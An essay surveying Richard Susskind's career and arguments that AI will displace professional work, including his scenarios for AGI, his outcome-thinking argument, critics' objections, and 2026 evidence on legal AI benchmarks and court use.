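# Richard Susskind on AI and the Automation of Professional Work

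## Susskind's career, his 2025 book and his six scenarios for AI

Richard Susskind is a British author and adviser who has argued since the 1980s that computers will change the law, and since 2015 that they will displace much of the work of all professions. He studied law at the University of Glasgow and wrote a doctorate on artificial intelligence and law at Oxford in the mid-1980s. From 1998 to 2023 he was Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales. According to his OECD speaker biography, *Richard Susskind*, he has been President of the Society for Computers and Law, a British association for people who work on technology law and legal technology, since 2011.

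Susskind's involvement with AI began in the late 1980s, when he and Phillip Capper built what Susskind thinks was the first commercial AI system for lawyers. It covered latent damage, the law on how long people have to sue over harm that stayed hidden at first. They wrote the rules by hand as a decision tree with more than two million possible paths, and the user's answers to questions determined which path the program followed. Modern AI instead learns from huge quantities of data. Susskind foresaw that machines would give legal guidance to people who are not lawyers, but in the American Arbitration Association's 2025 podcast *Systems vs. Mindsets* he said that he and his colleagues had not conceived of anything as powerful as generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images on request), and that it came far sooner than he had anticipated.

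Susskind saw slower change as an adviser to the judiciary. In *Richard Susskind steps down as Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, he recalled that judges had "almost no basic technology", not even email, when he started. He served six Lord Chief Justices. He also advises law firms, companies' legal departments and governments, and on his website, *Richard Susskind*, he reports giving about 100 talks a year. Part of his income depends on professionals finding his forecasts worth hearing, which is a reason to judge his arguments separately from his reputation.

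### The thesis through the books

Susskind counts *The Future of Law* (1996) as his fourth book, after three on early AI and law. Its thesis, which he restated in Practice Source's *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind’s, THE FUTURE OF LAW*, was that computers would in time change both how lawyers work and how courts deliver justice. He says this now looks "prosaic", but in 1996 only one person in 25 in the UK was online, and most lawyers had never seen the Web.

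*The End of Lawyers?* (2008) asked how much of lawyers' traditional work would survive once cheaper workers and software could do parts of it. People still quote the title against Susskind as a failed prophecy. In *How to Think About AI*, a Law Gazette review of the 2025 book, Cross calls that unfair because the 2008 title ended in a large question mark.

In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Susskind and his son Daniel, an economist, extended the argument beyond law to doctors, teachers, accountants, architects, the clergy and others. They presented the book's main argument in a lecture at Gresham College in London, Susskind and Susskind (2017), *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*. They see two futures for the professions. One is a more efficient version of what exists today. In the other, which they expect in the long run, "increasingly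 capable systems" gradually replace the professionals.

*Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) argued for judges deciding cases outside physical courtrooms. David Wilkins of Harvard Law School said in The Practice's *What Carries Over?* (2020) that remote courts were "just theory" when the book appeared. Within months, the pandemic had forced courts around the world to try them.

Susskind's *How to Think About AI* followed in March 2025. Oxford University Press scheduled a new edition of *The Future of Law* for September 2026 to mark its thirtieth anniversary. The new edition keeps the 1996 text unaltered and adds a commentary on each chapter and a restatement of Susskind's current views. Wilkins interviewed him about the anniversary for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Redesigning 19th-Century Institutions for 21st-Century Problems* (2026). That title fits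 Susskind's long-standing complaint that lawyers add new technology to old courts and firms without redesigning them.

Over thirty years, Susskind has widened his subject from legal practice to all expert work and, in his 2025 book, to the future of humanity. His main argument has stayed much the same. He argues that machines keep improving, and that people who want a problem solved will not stay loyal to the way professionals solve it now.

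### *How to Think About AI*

Susskind wrote *How to think about AI* (2025) for general readers and borrowed its subtitle, *A Guide for the Perplexed*, from the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides. The book is about 200 pages long and has five parts: "Understanding AI", "Thinking Differently", "Making AI Work", "Confronting the Risks" and "Contemplating the Future".

He opens with a short history of AI and some premises about technology. The second part is about how people reason about AI, especially the difference between judging a system by how it works inside and judging it by its results. In the third, he distinguishes three uses of AI: speeding up existing work, delivering a result in a new way, and removing the problem that made the work necessary. The fourth part covers categories of risk and ways of controlling them. The last covers machine consciousness, virtual reality, brain-computer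 links, and AI's place in evolution.

The premises in the first part matter most for his scenarios. Mlčáková's review in a Czech law and technology journal, *Susskind, R.: How to Think About AI* (2025), lists five of them. They are that machines are already enormously capable, that the technologies supporting them keep improving, that there is no finish line, that technologies not yet invented will shape the future, and that people do not fully understand how AI works. Susskind repeated the fourth in his *Foreword to the Computers & Law AI special issue* (2025), where he called it "disconcerting" to believe that the AI systems with the greatest impact do not exist yet. That belief is an extrapolation from the past that nobody can test in advance, and a reader who expects present methods to stop improving need not accept it.

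Reviewers noticed a darker mood than in his earlier work. In *Book review*, written for the website Legal Cheek, Botsford quoted Susskind's admission that he is "increasingly concerned and sometimes even scared" by the problems AI might cause, then asked, "Where has Reassuring Richard gone?" Morrison, in his review *How to Think About AI*, noted that Susskind admits he once rather overlooked the risks and now regards "saving humanity with and from AI" as the defining challenge of the age.

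Susskind is still hopeful about AI and sees no conflict between hope and concern. In a podcast interview, Axiom's *How to Think About AI* (2026), he said that AI is not a football team that one has to support or oppose. The historian Janet Abbate called his book "a book full of contradictions", both distrustful of the technology industry and admiring of it, in the closing paragraph of her review for the journal Metascience, reproduced in Naughton's *Abbate on Susskind on AI* (2026). Her criticism is weak if it concerns only his mixed attitude, since a technology can do both great good and great harm. It is stronger where Susskind relies on the industry for evidence, as he does when he estimates when AGI will arrive.

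### Six hypotheses about where AI is heading

People who work on AI disagree about how far it will go, and Susskind sorts their views into six hypotheses. He went through each at a London event for in-house lawyers, which Axiom describes in *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026). He did not say which one is right, though he does not treat them all alike.

Susskind rejects the hype hypothesis, which holds that AI's limitations will prevent wide adoption, the investment bubble will burst and people will go back to their old ways of working. He accepts that it has serious proponents, but says critics who infer AI's long-term limits from today's errors suffer from "technological myopia". So much money and effort is going into fixing those errors, he told the American Arbitration Association, that the chance of the market failing to overcome many of them is minimal. Because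 this argument relies on investment, it is stronger against the claim that today's systems will stay unreliable than against the claim that some deeper limit lies further on.

"GenAI+" is the view that generative AI will become fully reliable and need less and less human supervision, but that progress will then level off. Susskind told Axiom that he finds this "wildly more plausible" than hype. He expects such reliable systems by 2030, so in practice he thinks his readers should prepare for at least GenAI+.

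Susskind plans around the hypothesis of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches human performance across the full range of intellectual tasks. He adds that an AGI has to match people only in outcomes, and need not think or reason as they do or reproduce the workings of a brain. He says that such a machine could do everything "your doctor does" and everything an accountant does, so AGI in his sense has to equal trained practitioners across many fields. A system only as able as an average adult would not qualify.

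Under the superintelligence hypothesis, AI surpasses human performance and starts a rapid chain reaction, developing its own successors, with each generation better at building the next. As a sign of this, Susskind cited a statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that AI wrote nearly 100 percent of the code in recent versions. The example is relevant but not conclusive, because writing code is only one part of building an AI system. A chain reaction also needs machines that can choose which experiments to run and learn from the results.

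Susskind uses "singularity" to mean a merger of humans and machines, in which digital technology extends people's minds. Other writers often use the word for runaway self-improvement by machines, which he includes under superintelligence.

The sixth scenario, AI evolution, is that humanity's role may be to create a greater intelligence that then replaces it. Susskind's talks and advice centre on AGI, although The Critic's *Is the future bright?* (2025) presents AI evolution as his main focus.

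Several of these hypotheses could come true in turn. Reliable generative AI might arrive by 2030, AGI some years later, and superintelligence after that. The hype, GenAI+ and AGI hypotheses differ mainly over where progress stops. This helps to explain why Susskind can plan around AGI without ruling out what lies beyond it. It also helps to explain why he thinks nobody can "future-proof" a career, since no single preparation suits all six outcomes.

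### Planning for AGI between 2030 and 2035

The book's central recommendation is what Susskind calls what-if-AGI thinking, which means planning as if AGI has arrived, whether or not one expects it to. In a passage that Morrison quotes, he writes, "We should plan for AGI arriving between 2030 and 2035".

He offers the window as a supposition for planning. He told Axiom that he was not predicting that AGI will certainly come about, but that its effects, good and bad, would be so profound that leaders who fail to plan for it are guilty of "a dereliction of duty". In the book he also makes a stronger claim, calling AGI "a probable future".

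Susskind's argument is the one people use for insurance. A firm insures its building without believing it will burn down, because the risk is not negligible and the loss would be large. But insurance also has to be affordable. A law firm that stopped training junior lawyers because it expected AGI in 2032 would be short of senior lawyers if AGI had not arrived by 2045. Susskind partly addresses this problem by asking organisations to run two efforts in parallel, one to make today's work more efficient and one to think through what they should become in the 2030s. Thinking this through requires little money. The hard decision is how much to spend or give up before anyone knows whether or when AGI will arrive, and the slogan "what if AGI?" does not settle that.

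Susskind bases his window of 2030 to 2035 first on forecasts from the people who build the systems. He told the London audience that in 2022 leading developers put AGI 20 to 40 years away, and that many of them now say five to ten. Counted from mid-2026, that gives 2031 to 2036, which is close to his own window.

Some estimates are shorter still. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024, three to five years in January 2025, and "only a few years out now" in June 2026. The article considers the technology chiefs too optimistic but still puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50 percent. Susskind's dates are therefore not unusual, and they look cautious next to Hassabis's.

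The developers' estimates may be unreliable because they have products to sell and money to raise. Susskind himself warns that technology leaders are often too vested to speak reliably about AI's future effects, so Abbate's charge of contradiction has some merit here. Susskind could fairly reply that builders know more about the pace of their own work than about its consequences for society, but they have a financial interest in optimism even on technical questions. The shift in their estimates since 2022 is probably better evidence than any single date, because they had products to sell in 2022 too.

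Susskind also cites the pace of advance, saying that breakthroughs came every five to ten years in AI's early decades and now come every six to twelve months. When he made this point to the technology writer Bernard Marr for *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It* (2025), he added that he was counting breakthroughs in usage and ideas, "not necessarily technological breakthroughs". That makes the claim easier to accept but less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because new uses can multiply quickly while the underlying technology improves at a steady rate.

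The ground with numbers in it is computing power. Susskind told Marr that the computing power available for training AI systems doubles every six months, which means 20 doublings in a decade, and that this comes to "two to the power of 20, a 1-billion-fold increase". The count of doublings is right and the result is wrong by a factor of about a thousand:

- 10 doublings (5 years): 2^10 = 1,024, about a thousand-fold
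- 20 doublings (10 years): 2^20 = 1,048,576, about a million-fold
- 30 doublings (15 years): 2^30 = 1,073,741,824, about a billion-fold

At Susskind's rate, the increase since 2025 would be roughly a thousand-fold when his planning window opens and a million-fold when it closes in 2035. It would reach a billion-fold five years later, in 2040.

The slip does less damage than its size suggests, because a million-fold increase in ten years would still be extraordinary and nothing else in Susskind's case depends on the larger figure. The step from computing power to his conclusion is a bigger weakness. Companies have to keep paying for chips, electricity and buildings to sustain six-monthly doubling, and the trend could slow well before 2035. Even if it holds, computing power is only one of the things AGI requires. Susskind gave Marr no estimate of how much AGI would take, so a planner can't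 use either a million-fold or a billion-fold increase to judge whether to expect AGI in 2030, in 2035 or much later.

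## Why he thinks machines can replace professionals without working like them

Susskind's case for replacement starts from an account of why professions exist, which he worked out with his son Daniel for their 2015 book. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), an article based on that book, begins with the observation that nobody can know everything. People fall ill, get sued and owe tax without knowing what to do about it, so they turn to someone who does. Society organised that help through what the Susskinds call a grand bargain, which gave each profession the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services. In return, each profession became responsible for its own field, such as medicine or law.

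The Susskinds think the bargain no longer works. They complain that most people cannot afford first-rate professionals, that the professions rely on old-fashioned methods, that outsiders cannot follow what professionals do, and that the best experts help only a lucky few. Cost and scarcity matter most, because few people would mind the old-fashioned methods if everyone could afford an excellent lawyer.

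The Susskinds describe two futures for the professions. In the first, technology complements professionals, as when a doctor sees patients by video or an architect uses software to design a more complex building. In the second, it replaces them. The Susskinds expect both to continue in the medium term, before replacement dominates.

A profession could lose much of its work to substitution, as they use the word, before any machine could do that work alone. They describe six new ways of supplying expertise, and only one does without human experts altogether. In another, a nurse uses a diagnostic system to do work that used to require a doctor. In a third, patients advise each other online.

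Susskind gave a short version of the argument in an article for the British Academy's magazine, *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* (2018). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clients want outcomes, not professionals.
2. Machines can help to deliver those outcomes by means unlike a professional's.
3. When the new means are reliably cheaper, better, quicker or more convenient, the market switches to them.
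4. In the long run, therefore, systems will displace many of today's professionals, even where no machine can do the work as they do it.

His best example is tax. He writes that taxpayers don't want accountants but want the authorities to receive the right information in the right form. Fifty million Americans now file with online tools, and few of them seem to miss the social contact with an accountant.

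The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that clients are legally free to switch. Americans were free to switch in the case of tax filing because they may file their own returns. Under the grand bargain, however, the law reserves some services for members of a profession, and clients cannot switch to an alternative that the law forbids.

### Process-thinking and outcome-thinking

Many people reject the second premise because they look at how machines work and see nothing like expertise. In his 2025 book, Susskind calls this process-thinking. The alternative, outcome-thinking, means judging a system or service by its results for the people who use it.

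He illustrates the difference with the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who both wrote about AI. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's summary of the chapter, Chomsky thinks AI is close to worthless because he looks at the process, while Kissinger is impressed because he looks at the output. The Critic reverses them and describes Chomsky as the outcome-thinker, but Publishers Weekly agrees with the blog.

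Reviewers disagree about whether Susskind takes sides. Zhenwei Lyu, in the Irish Mathematical Society's Bulletin, reads him as saying that both ways of thinking are useful. Mlčáková thinks it is very evident which one he favors. She seems right, at least about the professions, because his first premise applies outcome-thinking to clients.

Outcome-thinkers still need some process-thinking because of the word "reliably" in the third premise. A record of good results shows how a system has performed on past cases, but knowing how it works helps in judging whether it will cope with an unfamiliar one.

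### The AI fallacy, not-us thinking and the "quasi-" words

Susskind calls the main mistake of process-thinkers the AI fallacy, the belief that machines can match human experts only by copying how they work. He once believed this himself. The rules in his 1980s legal system came from an expert's explanation of his own reasoning. Chess champions could not explain their intuition this way, so Susskind and his colleagues assumed no computer would beat one.

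In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without anyone needing to extract his intuition. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player considers perhaps 100 in a whole turn.

Deep Blue shows that a machine doesn't always have to copy an expert, but not that every kind of expert work can be done another way. The rules of chess settle who has won, so a programmer knows exactly what the machine should aim for, but much professional work has no such test.

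The Susskinds take on judgement, the hardest case, by asking what problem it solves. Their answer is uncertainty. They then ask whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person, and they think that in many cases it can. Their example is a Stanford system that assesses a photograph of a skin lesion by comparing it with 129,450 past cases, more than a dermatologist could expect to see in a lifetime.

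That is a good answer when the uncertainty is about a fact, such as whether a lesion is cancerous. It is weaker when a patient has to choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, because more past cases will not settle what the patient should value. But in September 2026 Susskind was still arguing that the need for human judgement will not stop AI taking on most of a lawyer's role, according to Rose (2026), in *Susskind*.

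In his book, Susskind uses the terms quasi-judgement, quasi-empathy and quasi-creativity for machine behaviour that has the effect of the human quality without the human process behind it. He told Marr that creativity is "a distinctively human process", but that machines can certainly combine ideas, words and images in ways nobody has before. Lyu's example of quasi-empathy is a chatbot that comforts someone in distress without feeling anything.

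With these words, Susskind can accept the process-thinker's point but deny that it matters to the client. Whether it matters depends on the quality in question. A new melody is new whatever produced it, but comfort may depend on its source, because some people are comforted by the belief that someone cares. In a talk that Legal Futures' *Susskind* covers, he cited research in which people preferred hugs from a robot, the HuggieBot, to human hugs for their "duration and intensity". This preference doesn't show whether people would rather have a robot than a friend.

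The AI fallacy also supports what Susskind calls not-us thinking, a professional's belief that AI will transform other people's work but not their own. Lawyers tell him that they are safe because machines lack the thought and creativity their work requires. Cross adds that a little technical knowledge makes this belief easier to hold. A lawyer who has learned that generative AI is a "glorified text-prediction engine" can dismiss it without asking whether the predicted text is any good.

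### The neurosurgeons and the online court

In 2017 Susskind told two thousand neurosurgeons that what patients really want is health, not neurosurgeons. He granted that a neurosurgeon is the best answer available today for some problems, but said that in 50 years or so people will probably find it remarkable that doctors used to cut heads and bodies open.

He was challenging surgeons who thought the future lay in robotic surgery. They were asking who or what would hold the scalpel, but he expected non-invasive techniques to make it unnecessary. When he retold the story to Marr in 2025, he emphasized prevention more and imagined tiny monitors that detect trouble before symptoms appear. He said people would prefer a fence that stops them falling off a cliff to an ambulance waiting below.

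The neurosurgery example suits his first premise unusually well, since hardly anyone values brain surgery for its own sake. It is also less about machines than it seems, because a new drug could put neurosurgeons out of work just as thoroughly.

Susskind's legal example is the online court, where the parties submit their evidence and arguments electronically and a human judge sends back a binding decision the same way. Court lawyers say that no machine could stand up and argue before a judge, and Susskind agrees that this is "light years" away, but an online court can decide a case without oral argument.

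This is why he objects to task-based thinking, which means splitting a job into tasks and asking which of them a machine could do. A new procedure can remove a task altogether, so an advocate can't conclude that the work is safe just because oral argument is beyond any machine. Susskind thinks most reports on the future of work overlook this and so greatly understate what AI will displace.

His position seems to conflict with advice he and Daniel had given only months earlier, to think about work "bottom-up in terms of tasks". They were arguing against the idea that a robot will one day arrive and take over a whole job, and a list of tasks is a good corrective to that. The two articles are compatible if readers take the list as a description of how people work now, rather than of what clients will always need.

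The online court also proves less than Susskind wants, because it supports the second premise but provides little evidence about the third. It removes the speech, but someone still has to write the argument, and that person may well be a lawyer. A market switch did not bring about the change either. Litigants do not choose a court's procedure as they would a product, so judges and governments have to move cases online.

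### Automation, innovation and elimination

In his 2025 book, Susskind describes three uses of AI, which he calls automation, innovation and elimination. Mlčáková reports a legal example of each. A law firm automates when it uses AI to run its office more efficiently. His example of innovation is online dispute resolution, which was not possible before. Elimination in law means preventing disputes from arising.

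Online dispute resolution already operates on a large scale. In their 2017 lecture, Susskind and Susskind said that eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year without traditional lawyers, 52 million of them without a human mediator either. They put the total at 40 times the number of civil claims in England and Wales. The courts could not have absorbed even a small part of those disputes, which shows how much demand they never met and suggests that eBay took little work from lawyers.

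Elimination can work by building rules into a system. The Susskinds' example is the card game solitaire. With real cards a player can cheat by putting a red five on a red six, but on a phone the card goes back where it came from. If more of life ran on such systems, people would break fewer rules and need fewer lawyers.

The law professor Frank Pasquale saw a danger in this in *Automating the Professions*, his review of the 2015 book for the Los Angeles Review of Books. He imagined red-light cameras that take fines straight from drivers' accounts, with no right of appeal. Such a system would eliminate work for traffic lawyers and also make "a mockery of due process". Dispute avoidance should mean preventing grievances, and taking away people's ability to raise them doesn't do that.

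Susskind thinks most organisations are stuck on automation. According to Mlčáková, he argues in his book that this is because automation is the only one of the three that a business can introduce while it keeps running. A law firm, for example, would put its work for current clients at risk if it redesigned its service from scratch. If he is right, the larger changes will come mainly from outsiders. The Susskinds had already noticed that many of the new competitors in their case studies were technology start-ups with no background in the profession.

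### Do clients want only outcomes?

Susskind admits three limits to outcome-thinking in his 2018 article, though he calls them "peripheral". One, which bears on the first premise, is that some ways of working might be worth keeping for their own sake. He says he struggles to find examples, and he rejects the courtroom as a general one.

Yet Susskind himself writes that litigants want their disputes resolved "fairly and with finality". Finality is an outcome, but fairness depends at least partly on the process. A litigant who loses without a hearing may have a complaint even if the judge reached the right answer, so a court that changes its procedure may also change what it delivers.

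John Flood, a professor of law and society at Griffith Law School in Australia, disputes the same premise on different grounds. In a reply to a short paper by Susskind, he says that Susskind neglects the trusted adviser. Flood argues that such advisers, in a way, "don't deliver outcomes" but offer interpretations, make connections and bring a wider view of the world than the client has. He adds that professions have cultures and values that attract people to them, and that measuring work only by its outcomes takes away its meaning.

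People who make the trusted-adviser argument insist that clients will always need an empathetic human counsellor. Susskind thinks they are confusing the current way of working with its purpose. On the interests of professionals themselves, he argues that if scientists developed an affordable vaccine against all cancers, nobody would restrict it to protect oncologists' livelihood and self-esteem.

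The vaccine example is a good answer to Flood's point about meaningful work, because preserving such work can't justify leaving patients worse off. It doesn't answer his point about advice, though. A vaccinated person no longer needs an oncologist, but someone deciding whether to sue a brother over a will may not know what outcome to want, and a good adviser helps them work that out.

Pasquale makes this argument more sharply, saying that the Susskinds "conflate the professional role with the delivery of expertise". Professionals repeatedly face conflicts of values, such as between a lawyer's duties to the client and to the court, and defining the task is often part of the job. In a later essay, *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale asks whether people agree on what would count as a cure in psychotherapy. Susskind says in his 2018 article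 that patients want, "roughly speaking", peace of mind. A machine needs a more exact target, which someone has to choose.

Susskind could reply, perhaps correctly, that clarity about one's aims is another outcome that a machine might deliver. But if everything a client values counts as an outcome, the first premise can't be false, and it no longer helps predict which services people will give up. The argument then depends entirely on the second premise.

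Some of Pasquale's other objections have not held up well. He doubted that diagnostic machines were near, partly because US regulators had acted against apps that claimed to detect skin cancer from photographs. The Susskinds could soon cite the Stanford system, which matched leading dermatologists at that task. His argument about values is stronger because it does not depend on what machines could do at the time.

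### Can a machine answer for its work?

In a 2026 article in *Counsel*, the magazine of the Bar of England and Wales, a barrister accepts that AI drafts and researches extraordinarily fast. The article responds to a *Spectator* piece about the end of lawyers, not to Susskind, but it bears on his second premise. The barrister argues that clients buy assurance as well as text, and that law is a "responsibility profession" whose core function a machine cannot replace until it can be struck off, sued for negligence or cross-examined.

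This objection is clever because it can accept that clients want outcomes, while adding that one of those outcomes is having someone to blame. A machine can't provide that, but a company selling legal guidance could promise to pay for its mistakes and insure itself against them, and many clients would settle for that. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, Pasquale proposes that every AI system identify its creator, controller and owner, so that some person or organisation is always responsible. If the law requires a lawyer's signature, one lawyer might sign for work that used to occupy ten.

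Responsibility is a stronger reason to keep human judges. The barrister doubts that any democracy will give the state's coercive power to an unaccountable algorithm. Susskind's online court keeps a human judge, and the Susskinds ask whether people would be comfortable with a machine that passed life sentences. They count this among the tasks that machines perhaps should not do even if they can.

Susskind's second limit is that a new system has to be sustainable, and it may need some of the old people and processes "to feed the new one". Pasquale points out that the data and algorithms behind AI come from "experienced and expert humans". Supervising AI takes experts too. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicted in November 2026 that AI may lead to a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it.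 According to the headline, these lawyers should train without AI.

Susskind is too quick to call this limit peripheral. Law firms have funded juniors' training partly by charging clients for the juniors' work. If clients stop paying for that work, someone else has to pay to train experts, and no individual firm has much reason to do so.

Flood has since moved somewhat closer to Susskind's view. In *Can AI Take Over the Legal System?* (2026), he sketches four possible futures for law in a world with artificial general intelligence. In one, machines do all routine commercial work, people handle only the most complex, sensitive or relationship-heavy matters, and the profession shrinks by 80 to 90 percent. He still says that AI may imitate empathy but "doesn't embody" it. Trusted advisers remain in that future, but as a small specialist trade, which is compatible with most of what Susskind predicts.

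### Would the market switch, and should it?

The remaining limit Susskind gives is that clients may not want what they need. He cites Steve Jobs's remark that people don't know what they want until someone shows it to them, which suggests that clients underrate new technology. But clients could also overrate it, for example by wanting a confident answer when they need a correct one.

This is a problem for the third premise, and the Susskinds' theory of the professions makes it worse. If people need professionals because they lack expert knowledge, they will often lack the knowledge to tell whether a machine's advice is better, though they can see that it is cheaper and quicker. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports that four in ten adults would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor about a legal question. This is some evidence that people will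 switch, but not that they will switch only when the service is as good.

Pasquale's deeper objection is that the decision to replace professionals should not be left to the market alone. The first of his proposed laws of robotics is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them, and he wants governments to use existing institutions to keep it in that role. His proposal is meant to prevent the third premise from coming true by renewing the grand bargain that Susskind wants to reopen, but it does not refute Susskind's forecast. Flood doubts that such protection would last against commercial pressure and the case for wider access to justice.

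The Susskinds are also wary of the market. They say that society has a choice about how to use these systems, and they warn that large technology companies could become the new gatekeepers of expertise. These companies would control clients' access to expertise, as the professions did, without having agreed to the professions' side of the bargain.

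## How his forecasts compare with what has happened to professional work

Susskind has put dates on enough of his forecasts for readers to check them. These are the main ones, with their status in December 2026:

- Within a decade, systems would be able to assess, diagnose and respond to clients' legal problems. He said this at a Law Society conference in May 2016, according to Collins (2016), in *Stark warning from Susskind*. This forecast is due.
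- Within 15 years, the traditional role of the lawyer would change radically or even disappear. Garber (2016), in *Traditional lawyer model under threat*, reported this a few days later. It is not due until 2031.
- Law firms would spend 2016 to 2020 finding cheaper people to do the work, and the 2020s would be the "decade of disruption". This comes from a 2017 podcast, summarised in UK Human Rights Blog's *The robots are taking over, and the legal profession is not immune*. The first half is due and the second is partly due.
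- "There will be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035", if the leaders of most AI companies are right about the speed of progress. The Law Gazette quotes this from an article he wrote for The Times in March 2025. It is not yet due.
- For the next two to three years AI will mainly make lawyers more efficient, and in the 2030s it will let people who are not lawyers handle legal work themselves. He said this at Axiom's London event in June 2026. The earlier part is not due until 2028 or 2029.
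- By the early 2030s generative AI will be reliable for most practical purposes, and most systems will need no human supervision. Rose reported this in September 2026. It is not yet due.

Some of these forecasts are about what AI can do, and others are about what happens to the people who do the work now. Susskind separated the two in 2016, when he told a conference that he expected capable systems within a decade but that the 2020s would bring "redeployment not unemployment", the Law Gazette reported.

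### The forecast that fell due in 2026

The ten years in Susskind's forecast ended on 3 May 2026. Eleven days later, a freelancer won £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court in London, with a case that software had largely prepared. She had used Garfield AI, a law firm that provides its services through AI. According to the Law Gazette, it generated her letters and claim and helped her challenge the defendant's counterclaim. Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win* adds that the firm prepared four witness statements and the trial bundles.

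A human barrister presented the case at the three-hour hearing. He called the AI-drafted documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". Legal Cheek reports that the client paid about £400 in fees and that the losing side brought a solicitor and a barrister.

This case alone is weak evidence, because a small debt is one of the simpler things people sue over. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, describes a much broader change. In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, a lecture to law teachers, Vos (2026) said that almost everyone now goes first to a system such as ChatGPT for legal advice. People also use these systems to write their claims, which has noticeably increased the number of County Court cases. Many of his colleagues tell him that people without lawyers now make better submissions.

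Susskind's 2016 forecast came true on a plain reading, since systems now assess legal problems and respond to them. He deserves credit for getting the date right, but less for foreseeing how it would happen, because he has said he never conceived of anything as powerful as generative AI. He also did not specify how good the responses would be.

### How good is AI at legal work?

A study led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford found the best result for AI in a direct comparison with legal experts. Sixteen law professors wrote 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, and wrote their own answers. They then made nearly 3,000 comparisons between answers without knowing which came from AI and which from another professor. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure so that style would not reveal which were which.

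Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the professors preferred the AI answer 75 percent of the time. They flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12 percent of their colleagues' answers. Many of the questions had no single right answer, so the result counts against the view that legal reasoning is beyond machines. However, the professors judged the answers, not how much students learned from them, and Nyarko said that how best to use such tools in teaching is an open question. The study is a weaker guide to legal practice, because a professor explaining contract law to a student has no client, deadline or messy file of documents.

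Tests that include more of a lawyer's job give lower scores. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top model scored 88.56 percent in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI gave thirteen models 413 research questions about US law and tools for searching the web and case law. The models had to find the relevant authorities, check that they were still valid and write a supported answer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9 percent of the questions fully right.

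That model is no longer Anthropic's strongest, so the figure is probably out of date. It also measures the model against experts' reference answers, so we can't tell from it how many of the questions a practising lawyer would get fully right with the same tools. Still, the gap between 88 and 43 percent is large. One reason may be that LegalBench supplies a clear question, whereas much of a lawyer's work is finding the question.

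*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that legal benchmarks test reasoning on material that someone with legal training has already prepared, so high scores are a reasonable guide to how AI will perform for a lawyer, but not for someone without one, who may not know which facts matter. *LexRubric* (2026) found a similar difference on Chinese legal tasks. Most of the strong models did better on judicial exam questions than on consultations, where they had to work out what the user wanted, organise the facts and give advice the user could act on.

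Susskind expects AI to make legal work more efficient in the next few years, and evidence that AI helps lawyers supports that forecast. It supports his forecast for the 2030s only indirectly, because that forecast is about people without lawyers.

*Magis-Bench* (2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from recent Brazilian exams for judicial posts, and even the best model earned less than 70 percent of the available marks. This doesn't show whether any of the models would have won a post, because their marks aren't compared with those of human candidates.

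Confident mistakes may be a bigger obstacle than low average scores. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law and found they handled established contract principles well but often missed recent changes to statutes. The rate of errors made with high confidence peaked at 31.7 percent. Clients can't easily guard against these errors because they sound just like correct answers.

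Lawyers do not always catch invented citations. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. One was *Ayinde v Haringey*. In the other, 18 of the 45 cited cases were invented, and the solicitor had trusted his client's research.

Susskind now predicts that keeping a human in the loop "will more likely diminish than improve performance". The invented citations partly support this, because they show that a careless supervisor adds nothing, but a careful one would have looked up the cases and found that they didn't exist. His forecast will hold only if systems make so few errors that even careful checking makes the work worse, and the systems tested in 2026 were still far from that.

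### Has the work gone?

The clearest challenge to Susskind on jobs came from Nick Abrahams, a partner-level technology specialist at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright and co-founder of the online legal service Lawpath. He wrote in the Law Gazette in 2025 that, nearly 17 years after *The End of Lawyers?*, there were "more lawyers than ever".

He gave no figures, but his argument depends more on the reasons the number might keep growing. He says technology creates legal work. Lawyers looking for evidence in a lawsuit used to search letters and memos, but with email they have to search thousands or even millions of messages. Cheaper advice would also bring in people who can't afford lawyers now. He compares this to mobile data, where the price per megabyte fell but people used so much more that their bills didn't fall.

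Abrahams also points to radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would make them obsolete within five years, yet their number in the US has grown by 1.4 percent a year since, or about 13 percent by 2025. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting a profession's disappearance from a machine's test scores.

Susskind would probably reply that Abrahams is testing his forecasts too early. In an undated speech that Rose reported, he called short-term claims about AI "hugely exaggerated" and said the real change would come in the 2030s and 2040s. He also forecast redeployment for the 2020s, so a growing profession in 2025 is consistent with his forecasts. This reply is fair, but it also means he can't claim much support from the 2020s.

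The total number of lawyers responds slowly to a fall in recruitment, because people who qualify at 25 may practise for 40 years. Any change should therefore appear in recruitment first, and there are early signs of one. Susskind told Axiom's audience that firms are already reducing their graduate intake. Vos, who disagrees with him about the future of lawyers, reports the same trend. He attributes it to clients who now bring an answer from AI, ask the lawyer to confirm it, and don't want to pay as much as they would have for the original advice.

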